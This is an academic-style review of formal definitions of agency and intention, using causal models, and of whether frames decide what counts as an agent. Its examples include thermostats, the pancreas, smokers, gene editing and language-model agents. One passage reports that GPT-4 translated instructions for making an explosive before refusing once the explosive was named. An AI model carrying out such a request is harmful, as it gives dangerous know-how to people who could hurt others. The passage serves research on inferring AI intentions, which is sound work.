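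In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that had to find its way to a goal on a grid. They compared its moves with the best possible ones and examined its internal states, where they found a rough map of where it and the goal were. Its moves were broadly consistent with this map. They conclude that behaviour alone isn't enough to show how an agent represents and pursues its goals. Such evidence could help with Carey's question about representations, at least for systems whose internal states researchers can examine.

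But a test based on internal states can also count too many systems as agents. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) counts a system as an agent if we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about a hidden world and choices within it. Even a machine with no outputs can then have "actions", which exist only in the interpretation. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, such a machine can't be an agent, because its actions have no consequences to change. The title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also suggests that whether a system has goals depends on who is interpreting it.

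A system can also adapt when one of its parts alone wouldn't. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an "actor-critic" system in machine learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the best prediction. If the rewards change but the critic's predictions stay fixed, the actor keeps choosing as before. If the critic can update its predictions, the actor's choices change with them, and the system as a whole pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could also model the pair as a single agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument by showing that the simpler model faithfully summarises the causal relations in the detailed one.

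A woman who takes whatever dose her doctor prescribes is like the actor. If insulin's effect reversed and the doctor's advice stayed the same, she would go on injecting. If the doctor saw her readings, the advice would change and she would stop. Someone with a healthy pancreas might feel ill when her insulin began to raise her glucose, go to hospital and get a drug that suppressed the insulin. She would have adapted by deciding to go to hospital, although her beta-cells hadn't adapted. That doesn't make her earlier insulin release an action, any more than being able to hold her breath makes every breath an action.

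## Can data show that a self-intervention was made for its effect?

A record of someone's ordinary insulin injections doesn't show which of their effects she wanted. The injections lower her glucose, help protect her nerves, make her fat cells store more fat, and leave small bruises. To find out whether she would stop injecting insulin if it raised her glucose, an experimenter has to make it raise her glucose, which is much harder than looking at a record.

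An action's effects occur together, so we can know all of them and still not know which one the agent intended. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, calls this the "fundamental problem" of teleological inference, which means inference about what an action is for. The woman who injects may care about lowering her glucose itself, about a later effect in the same causal chain, such as protecting her nerves, or about an effect on a separate branch, such as the approval of a nurse who is watching.

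Compagno's remedy is "interference", which means blocking one effect of an action and seeing whether the action continues. If athletes barred from competition train as much as before, they weren't training to win medals. An ordinary causal experiment would instead stop some athletes from training and count their medals.

### Two copies of one model

In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) add intentional interventions to causal models. An intentional intervention responds to what would otherwise have happened to a target *Y*, which must be an effect of *X*, the variable the agent sets. They write it as do⋆(*X*⋆ = *f*(*y*)), where *y* is the value *Y* would otherwise have had and *f* is the agent's rule for setting *X*.

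They represent such an intervention with two linked copies of a causal model, which together they call a structural final model. In the first copy every variable follows its usual equation, so this copy describes what would have happened without the agent. The second copy has the same outside factors and the same equations, except that the agent's rule replaces the equation for *X*. The rule takes the target's value from the first copy and sets the action in the second. Researchers observe only the second copy, because the agent did act. (With an ordinary counterfactual, they observe the unaltered world and imagine the altered one.)

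The doubling avoids a loop from temperature to a person's intention, to the heater, and back to temperature. Giving each variable a time, as in the unrolled glucose model, would also avoid the loop, but researchers would then need data from more than one moment.

Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal structure of the system and acts much faster than the outside factors change, so that those factors have the same values in both copies. If the weather changed while someone was walking to the heater, she would be acting on an outdated prediction.

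These assumptions suit heaters better than self-interventions. Insulin takes hours to have its full effect, and meanwhile the woman may climb some stairs or eat a biscuit. When Sally has her fridge locked at noon, she is acting on a forecast for ten in the evening. If she is wrong about how pie affects her diet, she also violates the first assumption. Compagno and Zennaro accept that they would have to relax that assumption for more complicated systems.

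### An agent that heats a room badly

Their main example is a simulated heater. The weather is bad (0) or good (1), and the heater is off (0) or on (1). Without an agent, each is a fair coin flip, and the room's temperature is their sum, plus a negligible amount of noise. The agent then follows a simple rule: it switches the heater on if the temperature would otherwise be below 0.5, and off if not. This gives four equally likely cases:

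| Weather | Heater without agent | Temperature without agent | Heater with agent | Temperature with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With the agent, the heater is on half the time in bad weather and never in good weather. The agentless model forbids this, because it contains no arrow between weather and heater and no common cause of the two. Compagno and Zennaro simulated 10,000 cases, and a standard statistical test detected the dependence. The final model explains it. The weather affects the temperature in the first copy, that temperature sets the heater in the second, and both copies have the same weather. (One list in their appendix gives the heater and the weather as independent in the final model too. This must be a slip, since their proof relies on the path just described.)

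The room is cold in a quarter of cases with or without the agent, but the agent lowers the average temperature from 1 to 0.75. In the second row, the agent foresees a warm room and so switches off the heater that would have warmed it.

A more sensible agent would leave the heater alone unless the room was going to be cold. Its room would never be cold, and its heater would be on all the time in bad weather and half the time in good weather. This dependence is exactly as strong as the first agent's, so its strength doesn't tell us how well an agent is doing. Compagno and Zennaro deliberately don't require *f* to be rational, because people often act badly or foolishly and still act for a purpose.

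A dependence that the model forbids can also appear because the model is wrong. For example, someone may have wired the heater to an outdoor sensor. Compagno and Zennaro therefore infer an agent only if there is good reason to trust the agentless model.

Their method also misses some agents. An agent that set the heater at random would create no dependence, though it might change how often the heater was on. One that always set the heater as it would have been anyway would not change the data. They compare this second case with an old philosophical puzzle about how an arm falling differs from someone lowering it at the speed it would have fallen. Frankfurt's coasting driver doesn't change the data either, as long as her car stays in its lane.

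### Smoking for pleasure

In their second example, an agent smokes, and smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage. To find out which effect the agent smokes for, researchers change each one separately. In the simulation, smoking adds 0.5 to pleasure and 0.3 to damage, and each also varies for other reasons. The agent smokes whenever its pleasure would otherwise be above 1, which by their equations is about 60% of the time. Fixing damage at zero doesn't change how often the agent smokes, but fixing pleasure at zero makes it stop altogether.

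This shows that smoking depends on pleasure and not on damage, but it doesn't show that the agent smokes *to get* pleasure. Suppose researchers fix pleasure at 2, whether or not the agent smokes. The agent follows the same rule and now smokes all the time, although smoking no longer adds to its pleasure. A person who smoked for pleasure would then have no reason to smoke.

The rule responds to the level of the target, not to whether the action affects it. The heater's rule has the same weakness. If the room stayed at 0 whatever the heater did, the agent would leave the heater on forever. Mechanised causal graphs would reveal this because they represent the heater's effect on temperature separately. A structural final model assumes that the agent knows about that effect, but nothing in the rule has to reflect this knowledge.

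### A thermostat leaves the same record

A thermostat that switched the heater on below 0.5 would produce the same data as the simulated agent. The thermostat responds to the actual temperature, and the agent responds to what the temperature would have been if it had not acted. Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent acts much faster than the weather changes, so the temperature just before it acts is a good guide to what the temperature would have been, and no record of weather and heaters could distinguish the agent from the thermostat.

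Ordinary controllers produce this kind of pattern in an extreme form. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a simple controller that held a variable steady against random disturbances. The correlation between the controller's output and the disturbances was −0.999, although the controller couldn't sense them. The correlation between its output and the variable it controlled was 0.002, although each directly affected the other. Similarly, the heating in a well-heated house closely follows the weather outside, while the indoor temperature hardly varies.

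The pancreas also produces this pattern in data. Suppose a model has arrows from meals to glucose and from insulin to glucose, but none into insulin. Under this model, meals and insulin should be independent. Real records would show that they rise together, and the method would flag an agent. A physiologist would instead say that the model lacked an arrow from glucose to insulin.

The pancreas would probably pass the smoking test too. If a drug stopped fat cells from storing fat and blood glucose stayed the same, the beta-cells in a simple model would probably release about as much insulin as before. If a drip raised blood glucose, they would release more. Someone using the method would conclude that the pancreas releases insulin in order to change blood glucose.

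We can distinguish the pancreas from the woman by holding glucose high whatever the insulin does, which physiologists can do for a few hours by continually adjusting a glucose drip. Kennaway warns that fixing a controlled variable means overpowering its controller, which may then behave unusually. Even so, a healthy pancreas keeps releasing insulin for as long as such an experiment usually lasts, although glucose doesn't fall. A woman injecting insulin would see from her meter that it was making no difference, and would eventually stop. Her glucose would be as high when she stopped as when she started, so her dose can't be a function of her glucose alone. Oddly, the pancreas fits the formal definition of an intentional intervention better than she does.

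In *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (2024), Compagno acknowledges that his final models can't establish whether something is an action. Researchers have to decide that first, and if they decide wrongly, they may describe room temperature as the "intended effect of a thermostat". He recommends keeping intentional explanations for cases that have no simpler explanation.

*Agents and Devices* (2018) calculates how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal, compared with assuming that it follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. Both assumptions predict everything a thermostat does, since it could be following the rule "on when cold" or pursuing the goal of a warm room. The choice between them then depends on how probable the observer thought each was beforehand, and the paper accepts that the result is relative to the observer.

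### What would have happened without her?

The first copy of the model has to leave out the agent and keep everything else. This is easy when the agent is someone resisting a cigarette, because without her effort she would smoke whenever she had a craving. If the record includes effort, it will show that she makes an effort when she has a craving and not otherwise, as the heater example would lead us to expect.

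But effort is hard to observe. Suppose we record only her cravings and whether she smokes, and she resists every time. The agentless model leads us to expect her to smoke whenever she has a craving, but she never does. Compagno and Zennaro's test doesn't reject the model, because it looks for a dependence that the model forbids. Here the missing dependence is one that the model allows but doesn't require, since an arrow from craving to smoking doesn't guarantee a correlation. Perfect self-control would show up only as a change in how often she smokes. Kennaway's controller was hidden in the same way, because it removed the correlation between two variables that affect each other.

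Leaving out the agent is harder when the agent is the system itself. Holding insulin at its resting level, as in the toy glucose loop, removes only one function of one organ. This shows that the beta-cells lowered glucose, which nobody disputed. To show that the organism lowered glucose, we would apparently have to remove the organism, which would also remove the blood that contains the glucose.

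Compagno and Zennaro's set-up avoids this difficulty because they treat the agent as outside the system it acts on. A house is still there when the person who controls its heater goes out. A cell that stopped repairing its DNA, however, would soon be too damaged to count as a working version of the same cell. We could still compare it with a cell that repairs its DNA for a short time, but we would again credit the repair enzymes.

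Deliberate gene editing does not cause this problem. The first copy describes the same patient with her genome unedited, and the second describes what happened after she chose the treatment. Her choice of edit depends on which gene is faulty, and therefore on what would have happened to her without the edit. So the method handles gene editing about as easily as it handles a locked fridge, and more easily than it handles insulin release.

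### Intending an effect

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by the agent's reasons. In its first formulation, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed under it. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so if they were going to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process, he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because guaranteeing its destruction would give him no reason to spare the garage.

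In symbols, if π is the agent's policy and π′ is an alternative, the agent intends the outcome *Y* if

E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[*U*, with *Y* as it would be under π]

Suppose that lower glucose is worth 10 to the woman with diabetes and the nuisance of injecting subtracts 1, so injecting is worth 9 and not injecting is worth 0. If her glucose were certain to fall anyway, not injecting would be worth 10 and would be the better choice, so she intends to lower her glucose. A guaranteed bruise wouldn't make skipping the injection more attractive, so she doesn't intend the bruise.

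People often have more than one reason for an action. Suppose Sally's diet and her promise to her sister are each worth 6 to her, and missing the pie subtracts 5, so refusing it is worth 7. If her diet were safe whatever she ate, eating the pie would be worth only 6, and she would still refuse. Ward and colleagues therefore allow an agent to intend a set of outcomes together. If both her diet and her promise were safe, eating the pie would be worth 12 and she would eat it, so she intends both. They also require the smallest set that would change her choice, which excludes side effects such as a shorter bill.

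(Their full definition adds one more refinement, because an agent may intend an outcome only in some circumstances. If a video app's recommendations keep a user watching, the app may intend that, but not on nights when he falls asleep with it running.)

If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is provably an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model, which represents how the agent thinks the world works. Roughly, this means that in the model, the outcome wouldn't have occurred without the decision, perhaps with some other facts held fixed. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and he is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, hitting this pedestrian doesn't kill his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle that way.

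This definition sorts the usual cases quite clearly:

- **Blood sugar.** The woman believes that her injection will lower her glucose, and she injects for that reason. Nobody has shown that a pancreas has a causal model in which its insulin lowers glucose, so there is no basis for saying that it intends to.
- **Resisting a cigarette.** A smoker who holds out in order to quit intends to quit. She also intends any necessary step, such as weakening her craving. If the craving were going to fade by itself, she could save herself the effort.
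- **Changing a genome.** A patient who chooses gene editing intends the change to her DNA as a means to better health, but not a cut in the wrong place. Zayner intended to disable his myostatin gene even if he failed, because intention depends on his model and not on his success. A cell repairing its DNA is in the same position as the pancreas.

Ward and colleagues' account explains how a person can intend a self-intervention, such as weakening a craving or changing a gene, as a means without wanting it for its own sake. It doesn't explain what makes something a decision, because whoever builds the model marks the decisions in advance. When Sally's hand trembles and she drops the pie, she gets what she wanted, but the definition gives the right answer only if someone has already left the tremble out of her decisions. Davidson's climber raised the same difficulty.

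### Reading intention from behaviour

We can seldom inspect an agent's causal model, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition. An agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that this agrees with the first definition if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better.

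CoinRun, a video game where a player runs right to collect a coin, illustrates the test. Researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so collecting the coin and reaching the end occurred together, like pleasure and lung damage in smoking. When they put a coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places changed course.

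The test is less reliable when guaranteeing an outcome also tells the agent something new. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence named the explosive, so GPT-4 may have refused because it only then recognised what the instructions were for.

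The behavioural definition gives an unclear answer for the pancreas. If a drug guaranteed that glucose would fall after a meal, the beta-cells would release less insulin, which is what we would expect if they released it in order to lower glucose. But they might be following the same rule as before, with less glucose to respond to. Ward and colleagues admit that the definition covers "a very broad range of systems". They recommend it most for systems that behave like rational agents, and a pancreas doesn't behave like one if it keeps releasing insulin when insulin raises glucose.

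Even a person's behaviour can leave her aim uncertain. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour without further assumptions, because many combinations fit the same behaviour. Suppose a woman injects insulin when her glucose is already low. She may want to harm herself, or she may believe that insulin raises glucose. Compagno and Zennaro rule out the second explanation by assuming that agents know the causal structure, so they would conclude that she wanted her glucose to fall. That conclusion would be wrong if she was mistaken about insulin and wanted her glucose to rise. Showing her that insulin lowers glucose would help to decide between the explanations, because she would stop if she had only been mistaken.

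## Does the verdict depend on how the modeller draws the system?

If insulin began to raise glucose, a woman with a glucose meter would soon stop injecting it, while a healthy pancreas would go on releasing it. But this compares the woman's behaviour over several weeks with the pancreas's over a few hours. The verdict on the pancreas can reverse if the modeller chooses a different frame, meaning the variables, boundary and timescale of the model.

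### From one pancreas to a lineage

Over a few hours, a pancreas follows roughly the same rule whatever insulin does, so it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. Over many generations, though, the most common rule in a population could change. Imagine that insulin raises glucose in everyone from now on, and that one person in a thousand has a variant pancreas that releases insulin when glucose is low instead of high. Children copy their parents' type, and people with the variant leave twice as many surviving children as everyone else. The ratio of variant to ordinary pancreases then starts at 1 to 999 and doubles each generation. About half the population has the variant after ten generations, and 99.9% have it after twenty, or roughly five hundred years.

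No pancreas has changed its rule, but the most common rule in the population has reversed because of the effects insulin now has. If insulin had no effects, the variant would bring no advantage and its share of the population would only drift at random. So the lineage passes the test when we model it as one system, even though each pancreas in it fails.

But a variant that held glucose steady and left its carriers with fewer children would disappear, so steady glucose would not be the lineage's goal. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a modeller leaves out the variable an agent ultimately values, their procedure labels one of that variable's causes as the goal instead. Given a model containing only insulin and glucose, the procedure would therefore misidentify the lineage's goal.

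The woman with the meter passes in a different way, because she changes her own rule within weeks after seeing what her injections did.

Changes to the genome follow the same pattern. Luria and Delbrück's bacteria fail the test individually, but each culture that contained mutants went from mostly sensitive to resistant, and a different virus would have left different mutants alive. Over longer periods, selection can also change a lineage's mutation rate. A patient who chooses gene editing adapts between doses.

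So within any one of these frames, blood sugar and the genome get the same verdict. A pancreas and a single bacterium both fail, while both lineages and both patients pass. The usual contrast appears when someone judges blood sugar in a frame wide enough to include evolution or a person's decisions, but mutation in a frame containing only one cell.

### Does the maker count?

Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdict on a simple system depends on whether the modeller includes the process that created it. A thermostat alone fails their test, but a thermostat together with its design process passes. They take the same view of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain reward. Training adapts the program's policy to its consequences, but the policy usually stays fixed afterwards. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness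 from whatever created them.

They use a thermometer to illustrate the effect of leaving variables out of a model. A blueprint determines what thermometer the factory builds, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. A modeller who includes all three variables finds that the designer chose the blueprint to get correct readings. If she leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer as a decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If she leaves out the readings, the procedure labels the thermometer as the goal.

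We can replace the blueprint with genes, the thermometer with the pancreas, and correct readings with steady glucose. Someone who leaves the genes out of the model will then classify the pancreas as a decision made to keep glucose steady. Insulin release may look like something the organism does partly because we make the same omission and credit the pancreas with an adaptation that took place among the organism's ancestors.

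In his comment on Kenton and colleagues' post, Leventov objects that most readers think of agents as physical systems and may find it highly counterintuitive to count a system and its creation process as one agent. The objection is strongest when the process includes people. If the maker of an insulin pump recalls it to fix the program, the maker has adapted and the pump hasn't, so we gain nothing by treating the two as one agent. Natural selection has no such maker, so the lineage is the only candidate. But a lineage foresees nothing, and it adapts only because members with the wrong rule leave fewer descendants.

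Dennett's distinction between Darwinian, Skinnerian, Popperian and Gregorian agents is largely one of timescale. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of cold weather, to which a person responds by putting on a coat and a species by evolving warmer fur. With reversed insulin, the toy population takes five hundred years to adapt by evolution, while someone learning from experience adapts after a few bad injections. Someone who works out the problem beforehand, or hears about it from the pharmacist, can adapt without a bad injection. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the speed of adaptation by changing mechanisms at these different timescales.

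The timescale also affects who benefits. The woman who suffers a bad injection learns from it herself, but people with ordinary pancreases gain nothing when the variant spreads.

### Is agency always relative to a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame, and that the frame rests on arbitrary commitments. They break agency into four conditions, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a prior choice.

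An agent needs a boundary, but there are often several reasonable places to draw it. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or not, depending on the activity. The same is true of an insulin pump. An agent must also be the source of its actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings, unlike a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. For this second requirement, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' point that the results of their own procedure depend on which variables the modeller includes.

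An agent also needs a goal, but a modeller can attribute one to anything. They could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Excluding these cases requires a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Finally, an agent must adapt, and someone has to decide which changes count as adaptation. A pancreas that releases more insulin when glucose is higher is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule relating glucose to insulin does.

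Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. They do show that you can't get a verdict from a causal model until someone has made these choices. They are less convincing when they call the choices arbitrary. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and the two don't conflict. Similarly, a pancreas doesn't adapt to reversed insulin and its lineage does, but anyone who asks about the pancreas has already chosen which of the two they mean.

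Abel and colleagues expect some readers to think that only boundaries depend on frames, and reply that the other conditions do too. But a more precise question helps with those conditions as well. Asking whether a system would change its rule because its actions had different consequences specifies which changes count as adaptation. We still have to decide what the rule is, and this can matter. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that, in the example of the mouse on ice, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only if the modeller draws mechanism nodes, although the causal models with and without them are essentially the same. One could answer that a graph without those nodes doesn't record what the mouse would do on different ice, so it gives no evidence either way and shouldn't be read as showing that there is no agent.

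### The observer's model and the system's own

We can predict a system from its physics, from what it is designed to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the third approach the intentional stance and, roughly, counts a system as an agent if that stance is useful. Abel and colleagues suggest using this idea to choose between frames, by preferring those with more predictive or explanatory power.

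Kenton and colleagues offer their definition as an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it. Their definition adds the requirement that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects, which excludes a rock that we might describe as wanting to block a pipe.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, worry that an "as-if" description of this kind may belong entirely to the observer. They compare how a living system and an observer each compress the system's many microscopic states. The living system compresses them into a few larger-scale variables, which then constrain what its molecules do. The observer compresses them in her own way and builds a model in which the system behaves as if it were pursuing some objective.

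They then define agency through two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state a system anticipates and the state that occurs, and it prompts the system to correct itself. The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and the observer's model of them.

On Horibe and Suzuki's account, a rolling stone isn't an agent because it has no larger-scale variables of its own. A Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, isn't an agent either, because its arms act on the valve directly, without compressing any information. A large language model compresses information and uses the result to constrain what it does next, but they don't count it as an agent, because its designers trained it to meet an outside objective. They attribute minimal agency to bacteria and the most to humans.

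They don't discuss the pancreas, but a beta-cell seems to have the right structure. The voltage across its membrane summarises the state of many ion channels and determines how much insulin the cell releases. An insulin pump's program also combines many readings into one estimate and sets the dose from it. The framework would distinguish the cell from the pump by their origin, because engineers gave the pump its objective.

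The internal gap is useful because it allows for agents that fail. A person with an anxiety disorder, for example, may keep anticipating threats that don't arrive, and Horibe and Suzuki count this as regulation gone wrong rather than as an absence of agency. The external gap is harder to interpret. Horibe and Suzuki say that it concerns how a system's organisation arises, so even a perfectly accurate model wouldn't settle whether the system is an agent. They reject the reading that the gap is only a matter of how badly observers predict the system, which would mean that bacteria lose some of their agency whenever biologists improve their models. But on their account, the origin of the organisation determines whether the system is an agent, and the gap is at most evidence of that origin.

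Their evidence also depends on a choice of timescale. *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. When experimenters reversed the relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken this response. A line of fruit flies kept in darkness for 1,400 generations acquired mutations that disabled genes for light receptors, though these may simply have accumulated because nothing in the dark selected against them. In both cases the lineage changed, but no single bacterium or fly reorganised itself. So we can distinguish the system from its observer without knowing whether the system is the organism or the lineage.

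### Why some frames are better than others

A realist about agency can accept that every model needs a frame and still hold that some frames are better, partly because they correctly predict the results of more interventions. Suppose one model says that a pancreas follows the rule *i* = *d*/2, and another says that it does whatever will keep glucose steady. Both fit an ordinary meal. But if experimenters reverse insulin's effect, or hold glucose high whatever the insulin does, only the fixed-rule model predicts that the pancreas will keep releasing insulin. For the woman with the syringe, only the goal-based model predicts that she will eventually stop injecting under the same interventions.

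This also deals with the rock and the broken thermostat. Jørgensen and colleagues note that if we model something as an agent that values every outcome equally, we make no false predictions, but only because we make no real ones. The same is true if we say that a rock has the goal of being a rock.

They use the same standard for groups, counting several agents as one larger agent only if we can successfully predict their joint behaviour by treating it as rational and goal-directed. We can extend this to organs. Suppose we treat the pancreas and kidneys as a single agent that aims at steady glucose. If insulin's effect were reversed, the kidneys would pass some of the excess glucose into the urine, as we would predict from that goal, but the pancreas would keep making the excess worse, so the goal would let us predict only part of their joint behaviour.

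Prediction can't be the only standard. Someone who could calculate what every molecule in the woman's body would do could predict her behaviour without mentioning goals or calling anything an agent. Dennett replies that this person would miss a real pattern. Many different arrangements of molecules lead her to stop injecting when she sees it isn't working, and a model in terms of goals covers them all. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* avoids comparing predictions, but machines with no outputs can pass its consistency test.

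Realists can also appeal to boundaries that a system maintains for itself. Ohmura and colleagues point out that if separating a system from its surroundings always took an outside agent, something would have to separate that agent from its surroundings too, and so on without end. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, reject any test that counts a system as an agent whenever an observer can identify a state it prefers, because a flame or a thermostat might pass. They look instead for systems that rebuild the structures they depend on. These structures wear out at different rates, so a system has timescales of its own. In a person, insulin lasts minutes in the blood, many enzymes last hours or days, and beta-cells can last years.

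López-Díaz and Gershenson treat Markov blankets, a statistical way of separating a system from its surroundings, as a modelling tool that can't by itself identify which boundaries a system produces. They also hold that an agent must do more than maintain itself, by adjusting how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen. For self-interventions, though, their approach is most useful for defining the self.

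### A boundary inside one body

In a self-intervention, the actor and the target are both inside the boundary the organism maintains, so that boundary doesn't show which is which. The standard formal division between agent and environment doesn't show it either. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines each as something that receives signals and sends others back, and notes that swapping the two sets of signals turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. For example, we could treat the pancreas as an agent that receives glucose and sends out insulin, or the rest of the body as an agent that receives insulin and sends out glucose.

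One way to break the symmetry is to ask which side adapts to the other, and why. Muscle exposed to high insulin for long enough becomes less responsive to it, so the muscle's rule changes when the pancreas's does. To show that the muscle is the actor, we would also have to show that its rule changed because of the effects of its own responses.

Self-intervention further constrains how the modeller can draw the system. The individual that acts must also be the one changed and, if the question is about its agency, the one that adapts. A lineage's adaptation is therefore not evidence that a person regulates her own glucose, because she is not the one that adapted. The frame must also last long enough for her to learn and end by the time she dies.

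The model also has to start early enough to include the relevant choice. MacDermott and colleagues remark that if Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency relative to a model containing only the sprinkler and the grass, though he might still be able to walk around his garden. Likewise, a smoker who has locked her cigarettes away has no choice about smoking in a model that covers only the evening, but a model that starts at noon includes her decision to lock them up.

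The modeller isn't entirely free to choose the variables inside the boundary either. Kenton and colleagues advise that no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. "Resisting the craving" and "having a craving" break this rule, because nobody can resist a craving she doesn't have. It would be better to replace "resisting the craving" with how hard she tries to keep her hand off the packet, which can vary even when she has no craving.

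We can then test whether a model should treat a smoker's craving as one of her aims or as an obstacle to them. Suppose two women who smoke are each offered a patch at noon that would remove their cravings for the day. One accepts it and also locks up her cigarettes, while the other refuses it and buys a spare packet. Even if they have smoked the same amount until now, a model that treats the craving as an obstacle predicts the first woman's behaviour, and a model that includes it among her aims predicts the second's. So the inner boundary lies in different places in the two women, and the modeller has to discover where.

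The verdict may also seem to change during the day. If the first smoker begs for the key at ten in the evening, a model of that hour alone will predict her behaviour best if it counts the craving among her aims. But a model of the whole day can treat the craving as something that sometimes overrides her aims, and this predicts both the locking and the begging, which is a good reason to prefer the whole-day model.

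These constraints help less with a bacterium. It may divide within half an hour, so it is unclear when the individual's lifetime ends and the lineage's history begins. If its descendants come to mutate less because mutation was harming them, a modeller can describe this as one system adapting or as many systems replacing one another, and no further intervention on the bacteria would rule out either description.
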